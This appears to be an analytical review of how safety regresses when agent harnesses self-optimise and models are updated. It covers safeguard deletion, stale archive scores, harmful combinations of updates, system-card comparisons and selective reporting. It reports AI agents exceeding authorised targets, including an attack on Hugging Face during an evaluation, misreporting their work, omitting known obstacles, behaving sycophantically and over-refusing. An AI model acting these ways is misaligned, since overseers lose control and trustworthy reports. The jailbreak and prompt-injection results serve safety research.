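Losing redundant safeguards matters once something else changes. In one AppWorld loop, a gate that rejected any edit causing new harm in its batch accepted three deletions of safeguards in a row, leaving only the credential check. The final harness misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek, and in 57.5% when So and colleagues ran it with the weaker Qwen3-30B.

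Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the owner label. When the harness kept the label and at least one other safeguard, the model misused credentials in two of 200 runs. It did so in nine of 40 runs with only the label and in 89 of 200 without it. The gate treated the label and the credential check as interchangeable because DeepSeek needed only one of them, but they were not interchangeable for Qwen3-30B, the weaker model.

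Among harnesses that were still protected under DeepSeek, those from other gates misused credentials more often under Qwen3-30B than those from the significance gate (30% against 0.4%). An operator could make the same switch to save money, or a provider could update a hosted model without notice. But few operators would use Qwen3-30B for this work, because it solved only about 5% of harmless AppWorld tasks. Under two stronger models, the gap was only 2.5 points and could have been due to chance. The experiment shows that the danger exists but gives little idea of how common it is among models that people would deploy.

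### Keeping the redundancy

Kumar, Talreja and Jha (2026) propose a check called a semantic floor in *Gate Presence Is Not a Safety Invariant*. As So and colleagues describe it, an edited safety gate must still behave like a reference version. The check would catch an edit that left a gate in place but stopped it working, though it would miss a masked deletion, because the behaviour stays the same. So and colleagues project that a floor of this kind would keep the AppWorld harness protected under DeepSeek while redundancy fell to one, but that misuse under Qwen3-30B would reach about 34% after 64 rounds. These projections come from a simulation of the general idea, and Kumar and colleagues' own method may do better.

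One remedy that So and colleagues tested is to freeze the safety text and let the loop edit everything else. In four loops where a model could otherwise rewrite freely, the final harnesses kept every safeguard and solved 73% of harmless tasks, the most of any group of loops with free rewriting. In OpsSim with three steps, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six harnesses protected, but task success was five points lower than with the simple score gate.

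The developer has to know which text matters for safety, and other text can undermine it. One of the four harnesses gained a tip telling the agent not to use steps on extra account checks. GEPA, an existing tool for optimising prompts, caused the same problem when So and colleagues ran it three times. It left the credential rules unchanged, but in two runs it rewrote the template for notes as an instruction to log in with the stored credentials. With DeepSeek, the rules still prevented harm. With Qwen3-30B, the two rewritten harnesses misused credentials in 2 of 40 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the original. The harm was confined to a few tasks, so these results illustrate the problem but are not an estimate of how often it occurs.

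The other remedy is to test the candidate with each of its safeguards removed in turn, and accept it only if every reduced version stays protected. This measures redundancy directly. In AppWorld, this gate kept all six harnesses protected with no loss of task success, using 1,228 extra harm runs across the six loops. In OpsSim with three steps, it also protected every harness, but only by keeping three safeguards that lowered task success by 35 points. The test is imprecise with 30 trap tasks per reduced version, since a version that causes harm 10% of the time passes in about 18% of tests. The gate also counts safeguards without examining their content, and in all three loops with free rewriting it accepted an edit that weakened the credential check.

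So and colleagues planted most of the deletions themselves, in two environments with one type of harm each, so their results do not show how often real optimisers remove safeguards. Strong models may also avoid a harm without being told. In AgentDojo, a public test of attacks on agents, with no written safeguard in place, four attacks succeeded in only six of 240 runs. Deleting a rule that the model follows anyway makes no difference until another model runs the harness, so the researchers recommend auditing a harness again after every change of model.

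### When a stored pass is out of date

A gate can also keep an unsafe version because it relies on an old test result. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) studies this in agents that need permission for certain actions. The original program checks permission before each action. To make it run more efficiently, a model edits the program to store the answer and check again only when the user's access token changes version. The edited program passes every test. Later, the service adds delegated permission, which someone else can withdraw without changing the token. After a withdrawal, the edited program keeps acting without permission, while the original still works correctly.

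In the first experiment, three models each optimised programs in 24 runs, with full testing in every round. When the new kind of permission was introduced, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol became unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail at permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. New tests exposed the failures, and the models soon repaired them if they kept editing the current program. But where the system chose programs from an archive by their stored scores, it kept running the unsafe ones.

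Retesting the program that was about to run removed all 22 unsafe programs from use, at least on the main tests, whereas all 22 stayed in use when the system retested only the programs that the model was about to edit.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with archive code from two existing systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of 48 runs, old scores kept an unsafe program in use for the whole experiment, although all 22 archives contained a correct program. They then compared old and refreshed scores after the same number of edits.

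| 48 runs after 60 edits | Unsafe, main tests | Unsafe, new combinations of events | Fully correct, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed scores | 0 | 3 | 43 |

Refreshing the scores solved most of the problem, but the new combinations still exposed failures that the main tests had missed.

### When every version fails

A non-regression rule normally keeps the predecessor when the candidate fails, which is a poor default if the predecessor is unsafe. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 failed programs to repair. In 14 cases across the two models, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, whereas returning to the original made them all safe.

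Recovery also depended on which version the models edited. After the models that had produced the 42 failures tried to repair them over six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe, compared with only one when the same models edited the original program instead. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder, so a better editor may gain less from starting again from the original.

A safer rule is to fall back on an older version that passes the current tests, and to pause the agent if none does. The older version needs retesting because some programs that had passed the old tests failed the new ones. In a longer study, loops that followed this rule ended with fully correct programs that cost on average over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of testing. This assumes that the original program is correct and that the tests measure the right thing. A developer whose first version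 had a flaw would have no safe version to fall back on.

### Edits that are safe only on their own

Two edits can each pass a safety test and still cause harm together. In an example from Zhang, Liu and colleagues, one update to a prompt adds a man named Bob to a group that may use the bank accounts on a list in the agent's memory. Another update adds an account to that list. Neither update is harmful alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

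To look for such failures, the researchers collected updates that existing methods had produced for an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools. They tested these updates in pairs, running the agent with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a failure only if the agent was safe and useful in every case except the one with both updates.

| Benchmark | Eligible cases | Unsafe with both updates | Still unsafe after SHE's check | Still unsafe with the runtime monitor |
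|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 5 | 1 |

They also found 18 cases in which three updates caused harm when combined, although every pair of them was safe. None of the updates was an attack. The failure rates range from 1.5% to 18% because the benchmarks differ greatly, and the rates do not show how common the problem is in practice.

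*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, also called SHE, for automatically improving an agent's safeguards. According to its code repository, SHE divides the harness into a system prompt, a rule bank, a safety memory and a tool policy. When the agent does something unsafe, SHE identifies the part responsible, makes a limited edit to it and evaluates the result on safety and task completion. It keeps the best harness so far.

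SHE tests the whole harness, not just the edited part, so it can catch bad combinations of updates. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' comparison, it caught 31 of the 43 failures. It can miss a combination if no test task uses both updates at once. It also needs many test runs, between 260 and 1,200 per update.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten versions of memory, ten of the prompts and skills, and ten of the tools, there are 1,300 ways to combine versions from two or three of these groups. An eleventh tool version adds 120 more. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that keeps a list of combinations whose parts are likely to interact. When an action involves all the parts of a listed combination, the monitor checks the action before it takes effect. It missed three of the 43 failures and checked only 20% to 34% of actions.

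The monitor's lead over SHE needs independent confirmation, because the numbers are small and the researchers designed both the monitor and the comparison. The monitor can also miss interactions that are not on its list. Even so, the results are another reason to test the whole configuration and to keep checking the agent's actions after release.

### What a machine-checked gate guarantees

Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, tries to replace some of this testing with proof. Before adding a capability, the developer writes automated tests that it must pass, and every later change must also pass all the earlier tests. A few fixed rules must hold in every release. Soni applied the method to Antahkarana, an open-source system for running agents.

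Its central rule is that every action needs a single-use token, which an approval step issues for that action. Soni wrote a simplified model of this process and had a program check all 291 reachable states, none of which broke the rule. To show that the program could find a violation, Soni added a way around the approval step, and the program found it in four steps. The central rules stayed the same through six further releases, while the test suite grew from 122 to 563 tests.

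These guarantees apply only to models with between eight and 291 states, which describe the logic of approvals, memory and permissions. The models leave out the learned component that estimates how risky an action is. If this component rates a harmful action as safe, the approval step issues a token and the action goes ahead without breaking any rule. The proof shows that every action is checked, but not that the check gives the right answer, which safety recall depends on. The real code may also differ from the model. Soni replays records of real runs through the model to look for differences, but acknowledges that this does not rule them out.

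Antahkarana also lets the system make its own policy rules stricter by itself, but a person must approve any loosening. That would block the plain deletions in So and colleagues' experiments, if the software recognised them as loosening. A program can easily recognise loosening in a numerical threshold or a list of banned actions, but would have more trouble with a reworded sentence, such as the account check that applied only when the agent was already unsure. A system that can only become stricter by itself may also refuse more and more harmless requests, so the developer still has to measure over-refusal.

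A later release of Antahkarana lets the system improve its own abilities. The gate accepts a change only if it brings a verified gain, passes a red-team test and is tested with an up-to-date evaluation. The system cannot edit these criteria. Soni's program checked the gate's logic over all 72 possible inputs, but a masked deletion of a safeguard could still satisfy every criterion, because the gain is real and the red team finds no new harm under the current model. Antahkarana would need another criterion to catch such a deletion, such as testing with each safeguard removed.

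In one run with a small model, the gate accepted a change that raised accuracy from 20% to 70% and rejected another that only made the model more confident. All these results come from Soni's own tests. Soni has announced a public challenge for outsiders to attack the system, but had no results from it when the paper appeared.

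## What developers check and publish when they update a model

At the large AI companies, people decide whether to release an update, and the company usually publishes a system card with it. Most of these cards now compare the new model with an older one, so outsiders can check some of the developer's reasoning.

### One update, line by line

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's GPT-5.5 Instant with updated versions of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. The card for the update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives scores for six versions on the same difficult conversations. Each score is the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's policy, measured with the product's filters switched off. The table shows three of the versions.

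| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant, launch | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Change from launch | Change from June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 91.3% | 96.7% | 95.9% | +4.6 | −0.8 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 95.7% | 98.7% | 99.7% | +4.0 | +1.0 |
| Extremism | 92.5% | 94.3% | 90.6% | −1.9 | −3.7 |
| Hate | 100.0% | 96.5% | 98.2% | −1.8 | +1.7 |
| Self-harm | 84.4% | 93.7% | 93.4% | +9.0 | −0.3 |
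| Gore | 60.4% | 82.7% | 76.5% | +16.1 | −6.2 |
| Sexual content | 83.6% | 97.0% | 91.4% | +7.8 | −5.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9% | 93.9% | 92.2% | +9.3 | −1.7 |

Sol did better than the launch version of GPT-5.5 Instant in six of the eight categories, but worse than the June update in six. In its text, OpenAI compares Sol with the June update, which is the right comparison because ChatGPT was running that version.

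The two scores for illicit behaviour and the one for self-harm changed by a percentage point or less, and the hate score improved slightly. OpenAI reports statistically significant differences only for gore, where policy-breaking replies rose from 17.3% to 23.5%, and sexual content, where they rose from 3.0% to 8.6%. OpenAI says that a separate safeguard stops graphic erotic content from reaching users, and that it further restricts both gore and sexual content for users it believes are under 18. It names no extra safeguard against gore for adults.

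The extremism score fell by 3.7 points, which OpenAI counts as no significant difference. The card does not give the number of cases, but we can guess it from the scores. The six versions produced only three different scores, and if each case is a single pass-or-fail answer, a test would need at least 53 cases to produce all three. With 53 cases, Sol would have failed two more than the June update. Even if those two were the only cases whose results changed, the largest plausible loss under the non-inferiority formula would be roughly eight points.

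The last line of the table shows how small losses add up. On sexual content involving minors, the May update, which the table leaves out, scored 99.1%, June scored 93.9% and August scored 92.2%. OpenAI found no significant difference between June and August, but over the two updates the share of policy-breaking replies rose from 0.9% to 7.8%. Some of that rise may be noise. A comparison with a fixed baseline would have tested the whole decline at once.

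Readers also can't check the card's claims about statistical significance. In its new tests for teenage users, the score on eating disorders rose from 63.5% to 80.8%, but OpenAI says it observed no statistically significant differences. Another version scored 63.7%. If each case is a single pass-or-fail answer, scores as close as 63.5% and 63.7% require at least 334 cases, and a 17-point gain on that many independent cases would be clearly significant. Either OpenAI's sentence is loosely worded or the test has far fewer than 334 independent cases. A developer could settle the question by publishing the number of cases and a confidence interval.

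The card's clearest regression appeared in a test where a simulated user converses with the model and reacts to its replies. On self-harm, the share of acceptable messages fell from 96.7% for the June update to 90.1% for Sol, so the unacceptable share tripled. OpenAI calls the drop statistically significant. The test with fixed conversations had shown almost no change. OpenAI released the model anyway because online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It promised to monitor the problem and investigate why the simulated and online results differed.

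### What the flagship cards compare

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 3 September and compares Astra mainly with one predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the difficult conversations, Astra matched or beat Sol throughout. Unlike the August card, this one also covers over-refusal, with a chart that plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra improved on both.

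A table on known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) gives 95% confidence intervals. But attacking models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the test favours Astra for the same reason that replayed attacks favoured newer versions of Gemma. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected the older models to do worse. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which checks whether Astra learned only one attacker's style but does not remove the bias against the older models.

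A second jailbreak test is fairer because the attackers adapt to each model's answers over several turns. When attackers get *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it withstands all *n*. Astra did better on this test too. Its success rate against prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so it failed about one-eighteenth as often as before. OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

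The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, adds a test inspired by a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute found a change in the other direction. In its simulations, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be true because the tests measure different kinds of unauthorised behaviour, but a summary that calls Astra "better aligned" hides the increase in supply-chain attacks.

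The card mentions one check that can stop a model. Before OpenAI's staff can use a model of this class widely as a coding agent, it must go through a "blocking" alignment evaluation and a period of restricted use. OpenAI introduced this rule after the July incident. The card doesn't give a pass mark. The card also reports that Astra's written reasoning has become harder to monitor.

Anthropic and Google publish comparisons too. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, which is more than 200 pages long and compares the model with earlier versions of Opus. Anthropic states that it tested the final released version, but some of its figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest score among several internal versions, including some without safeguards. The highest score is a cautious estimate of what the model could do, but a poor baseline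 for the next release because no customer ever used the version that produced it.

Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports changes in safety and refusal rates relative to Gemini 3 Pro. Readers also need the rates themselves to work out how much the number of failures grew.

### Regressions that developers admitted

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reported a regression on self-harm prompts that included an image. GPT-5 Thinking had scored 97.6% and GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 93.6%, so unsafe replies rose from 2.4% to 6.4%. The new model also showed what OpenAI called light regressions on harassment, hateful language and sexual content. OpenAI released the model and said it was working on improvements.

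The same addendum explains that online experiments offer limited reassurance because undesirable replies in sensitive conversations are very rare and the trials are small, so the estimates have wide error bars. For example, if one reply in 10,000 is undesirable and a trial collects 20,000 replies from each version, an unchanged model would give two undesirable replies on average. It would also give four or more about 14% of the time, so a real doubling of the rate would be hard to tell from chance.

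Outsiders cannot easily tell from the score in a later card whether OpenAI repaired a regression, because the tests change. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and the GPT-5.1 addendum, published 16 days later, both give scores for the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant.

| Test | Published | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 27 October | 93.3% | 92.5% |
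| Extremism | 12 November | 92.2% | 97.8% |
| Emotional reliance | 27 October | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 12 November | 68.8% | 98.6% |

On extremism, the October version is slightly worse than the August one in the first document and 5.6 points better in the second. The emotional reliance test, which checks for replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, was new in October, and OpenAI had warned that it might change. The August version's score on it rose by 18 points between the two documents. Only scores from the same document are safe to compare. OpenAI followed one good practice by also running the new tests on the August version. Otherwise, it would have had no evidence that the update had improved anything on those tests.

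Google reported a similar decline in 2025. Automated judges scored Gemini 2.5 Flash 4.1% worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on the safety of its text replies to text prompts, and 9.6% worse on its replies to images. Google attributed the declines partly to false alarms, but acknowledged that the model sometimes produced content that broke Google's policy when a user explicitly asked for it. It also noted a tension between following instructions and refusing sensitive requests, the same trade-off that arose with GPT-5.3 Instant.

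### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version agreed with users far too readily. It flattered them, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. In a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how the update came to be released despite these problems.

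The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so training on their approval can make a model more agreeable.

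Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so they had no score to support their concern. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the rollout on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the sycophancy, and began restoring the old version the next day.

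This update would have passed a non-regression rule, because none of the test cases measured the behaviour that got worse. Adding more cases of the same kind would not have helped. The fault may even have improved the trial results, since the users who liked the model may have liked being agreed with.

OpenAI changed its release process in response. It said it would treat problems with deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements looked good and the evidence came from testers' impressions. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates early and publish the known limitations of its updates, including minor updates.

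### A model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

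Mint reports that the model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. An agent that keeps trying may be more useful, but it also has more chances to exceed its authority. OpenAI intends to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

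Unlike in the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had tests for the behaviour that got worse. By September 2026, it had also disclosed several incidents in which its agents broke out of their limits, and it had paused training of its most advanced models. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with the same results in ordinary circumstances. Press accounts of the decision don't give the model's scores or the level it failed to reach.

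On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. On 17 November, it published *GPT-6.2 System Card*, which covers new versions of Astra and Sol. In the second, OpenAI admits two regressions, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models resisted jailbreaks less well at first, and OpenAI adjusted the boundary at which they refuse high-risk requests. Thezvi thinks this solved only part of the problem. The adjusted models also need to be tested again for over-refusal.

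The other regression resembles the fault that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI released both models. Leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misreporting an action, and the decline may have been smaller than GPT-6.1 Astra's. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests to tell whether the GPT-6.2 models met the earlier standard or OpenAI lowered it.

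OpenAI has since described a more formal process. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that a policy statement OpenAI issued on 18 November requires safety cases during training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to continue with. OpenAI expects this requirement to slow its releases.

### Which model do the results describe?

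In August 2026, OpenAI was running two models under the name GPT-5.6 Sol. ChatGPT used the August version, while its coding product, Codex, still used the July one. The August card distinguishes them by month, but someone who knows only that name cannot tell which results apply.

Abraham and Bucknall examined how well nine companies that sell access to their own models let outsiders make this link. Seven of the nine publish quantitative safety metrics, and six publish safety comparisons between versions. DeepSeek and Mistral do neither. Only two companies flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes, so there may be little public record of a change made between major releases.

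Two of their counts were zero. The first was for what they call a round trip from a model's answer to its evaluation, in which an outsider takes an answer from the developer's programming interface, identifies the exact version that produced it, and finds that version's safety results. None of the nine offers a way to verify this link. The interface returns a model name, but the outsider has to trust the company that the weights, system prompt and filters are the ones it tested. Anthropic comes closest, by naming a fixed version in its evaluations. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 uses the names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while its interface offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not match the two sets of names.

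None of the nine companies ties its content policies to a model version; they all apply them to the service as a whole. Readers therefore cannot tell which policy a judge applied when it labelled a reply unsafe, or whether that policy is still in force. If the policy changed between two cards, a score could rise because the rules became looser.

One person scored all nine companies, and a co-author audited the evidence but did not score the companies independently. The scores of zero are probably sound, because the researchers searched for counterexamples before recording each one. They looked only at public documents and interfaces, so they would have missed any better records a company keeps internally.

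Names that stay the same while the model changes make the missing link important. The name "deepseek-chat" led to ten successive releases over 19 months. To deal with such changes, Abraham and Bucknall propose that three kinds of change should each trigger a duty:

- If capability or refusal behaviour shifts beyond a set threshold on fixed tests, or a new dangerous capability appears, the developer evaluates the model again in full.
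- If the model's answers to a large set of prompts drift beyond a threshold, the developer updates its documentation.
- If the developer changes a component such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing of requests, it discloses the change within a fixed period.

The researchers offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and they expect some developers to tune models to the tests that trigger the duties. Under the proposal, outsiders would learn of changes more often, but they would also need a fixed identifier to confirm which version is running. The hosting company Replicate already labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents, and keeps old versions available. An evaluator who notes the hash can later check that the host is offering the same version. For a closed model, the hash would have to cover the prompt and filters as well as the weights.

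Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for researchers who test models in the public interest. Six of the nine companies have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it, so an outsider who tries to verify a comparison may be breaking a contract.

### Duties to re-test, duties to disclose and bans on regression

Existing rules for AI mostly require developers to re-test a new version and disclose the results. Only a ban on regression would stop a developer that meets both duties from releasing a version that did worse than the old one.

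Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and focuses on large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs this chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models explaining why the risks are acceptable.

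If a change materially undermines that explanation, the developer has to update the report. Further training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use can all have this effect. When the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. It also has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The developer reports to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary. Abraham and Bucknall object that such rules depend on words like "material" without saying how much behaviour has to change.

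The Code lets a developer skip some duties, such as bringing in outside evaluators, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already gone through the process. To qualify, the developer must find no materially different way for the model to cause the harm. The model must also score no higher than the reference on light tests, within a negligible margin of error, and have no known difference that could foreseeably raise the risk. A higher score counts against the model because these tests measure capability. A model that fails the conditions can still go on sale after a full assessment, so the exemption does not work as a non-regression rule.

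This comparison could miss a loss of safety recall. A new version with the same knowledge of biology but weaker refusals would get the same score on a capability test, and the developer would have to notice the weaker refusals under the last condition. Sol's declines on gore and sexual content mostly fall outside the risks the chapter focuses on.

The developers' safety frameworks also respond mainly to gains in capability. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models that advance the frontier, and smaller updates if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. Anthropic's policy at that time required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Under its first framework, from 2024, Google aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of further training. An update that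 left capability unchanged but made the model refuse less would not have met any of these triggers. For the August 2026 update, OpenAI repeated its capability tests and kept both models in the same risk categories. It reached no verdict on the self-harm regression under its framework and handled it through its ordinary release decision.

A French railway principle known as GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), which the European standard EN 50126 describes, requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as any equivalent existing system. Because the rule applies to overall risk, a new train may have slightly riskier doors if better brakes more than make up for them. Similarly, a gain on fraud can offset a loss on self-harm in an overall recall score, so a developer that adopted the rule for AI would still need separate limits for severe harms.

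The railway rule also depends on estimates of how often accidents happen in service. OpenAI's main safety tests cannot provide such estimates because they use only difficult conversations. To apply a similar rule to ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to estimate how often each version causes harm in real use. Its online trials have so far produced imprecise estimates.

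## Selective reporting by the developer

A developer can make a less safe model look safer by choosing which results to publish, even if every published figure is correct. In an invented example, a developer tests a model on five categories of harm, with 200 cases in each.

| Category | Predecessor safe | Candidate safe |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 190 | 194 |
| Violence | 190 | 194 |
| Harassment | 190 | 193 |
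| Extremism | 190 | 193 |
| Self-harm | 190 | 170 |
| **All five** | **950 (95%)** | **944 (94.4%)** |
| **Without self-harm** | **760 (95%)** | **774 (96.75%)** |

Safety recall falls from 95% to 94.4% across all the results. If the developer leaves out the self-harm results, recall appears to rise to 96.75%, and readers do not learn that harmful answers about self-harm tripled, from 10 to 30.

### Six choices that flatter a candidate

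Other choices can improve the same candidate's appearance.

| The developer's choice | What a reader sees | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak predecessor | 94.4%, up from 93% | Which version were customers using just before the update? |
| Favourable checkpoint or configuration | 95.4%, up from 95% | How many did the developer test, and did it release this one? |
| Changed test set or judge | 95%, no change | Did the predecessor face the same cases and the same judge? |
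| Dropped category | 96.75%, up from 95% | Which categories appear in the policy or the last report but not here? |
| Average instead of worst result | 94.4%, down slightly from 95% | Which category fell furthest, and by how much? |
| Silence after a bad test | No score, or a statement that a review took place | Which tests did the developer run, and where are the results? |

The weak predecessor in the table is an older version with a recall of 93%. The choice of predecessor matters in practice. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the launch version of GPT-5.5 Instant in six of eight categories but worse than the June update in six.

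A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved during training. Suppose the developer tests eight equally safe checkpoints, each with a true recall of 94.4%, on 1,000 cases. Each measured score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the eight scores will be too high by 1.42 standard errors on average, or about one point, because of the optimizer's curse. Reporting only that score turns a loss of 0.6 points into an apparent gain of 0.4. If the developer also leaves out self-harm, the expected score is about 97.6%. Checkpoints tested on the same cases tend to share errors, which reduces the apparent gain.

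Changing the judge can also hide the loss. The candidate gave 56 harmful answers, so a new judge that misses six of them would raise the candidate's score to the predecessor's old 95%. Readers can seldom check for this. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) tried to replay claims in 114 cases from Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, and had to stop in 103. In 35 cases there were no fixed outputs for comparing the same systems, and in nine there was no single record of the replies, the judge and its verdicts.

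A test's format can matter as much as its judge. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, where a higher score means a more dangerous capability. OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice version. On a harder version, which requires picking every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, an increase that the easier version did not show. But the test's designers recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, so the tie is not evidence that OpenAI meant to hide anything.

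Even an average over all the cases can be misleading. If the two versions' labels differ on only 34 cases, the fewest that the totals allow, the lower bound on the change in overall recall is about −1.6 points. The candidate therefore passes a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin, even though its recall on self-harm has fallen by ten points.

### Publishing the best of many scores

The best-documented case of choosing among scores is from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and each model gets a score based on the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4,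 and ten from Google in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories.

To see what a developer could gain by publishing only its best score, researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can explain the difference. A developer that published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. A developer has good reason to release its better version, but the score it used to choose that version will tend to be too high.

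It is unclear how much companies gained in practice. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, and they report conflicting results from their simulation: a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena. The site measures which answers people prefer, which may have little to do with safety, but the same selection effect applies to any noisy score.

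Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit", according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026). He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Someone reading results reported this way could believe that one model had achieved all the scores.

Llama 4 may not be typical. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' capabilities twice, once from benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores and once from other benchmarks. If developers were tuning models to the first group or publishing only flattering scores, models should look more capable on it. The paper found no statistically significant evidence that they did. A modest effect is still possible, and the benchmarks measured capability rather than safety, but the result is a reason not to assume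 that every developer inflates its scores.

### When the tested model is not the released one

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, the system card showed the model doing worse than its preview version on several tests. According to thezvi's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. Roon said the tests of dangerous capabilities used an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions.

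Testing a weaker checkpoint understates a model's dangerous capabilities, so the mismatch could have made o1 look safer. The effect on refusals is harder to judge, because the tested checkpoint did worse on StrongReject, a public jailbreak test, and readers could not tell whether the released model had the same weakness. Roon blamed the pace of development, which required OpenAI to write more cards. This account comes from one critic, who published about two days after sending OpenAI his questions and says it had not answered them in substance by then.

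OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* later handled a similar situation better. It named two checkpoints and said that red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants had used the nearly final one, while all other tests used the launched model. OpenAI also said the earlier results remained valid for the final version. Readers still had to trust the company about which version was running, but they knew which results to treat with caution.

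### What developers leave out, and why

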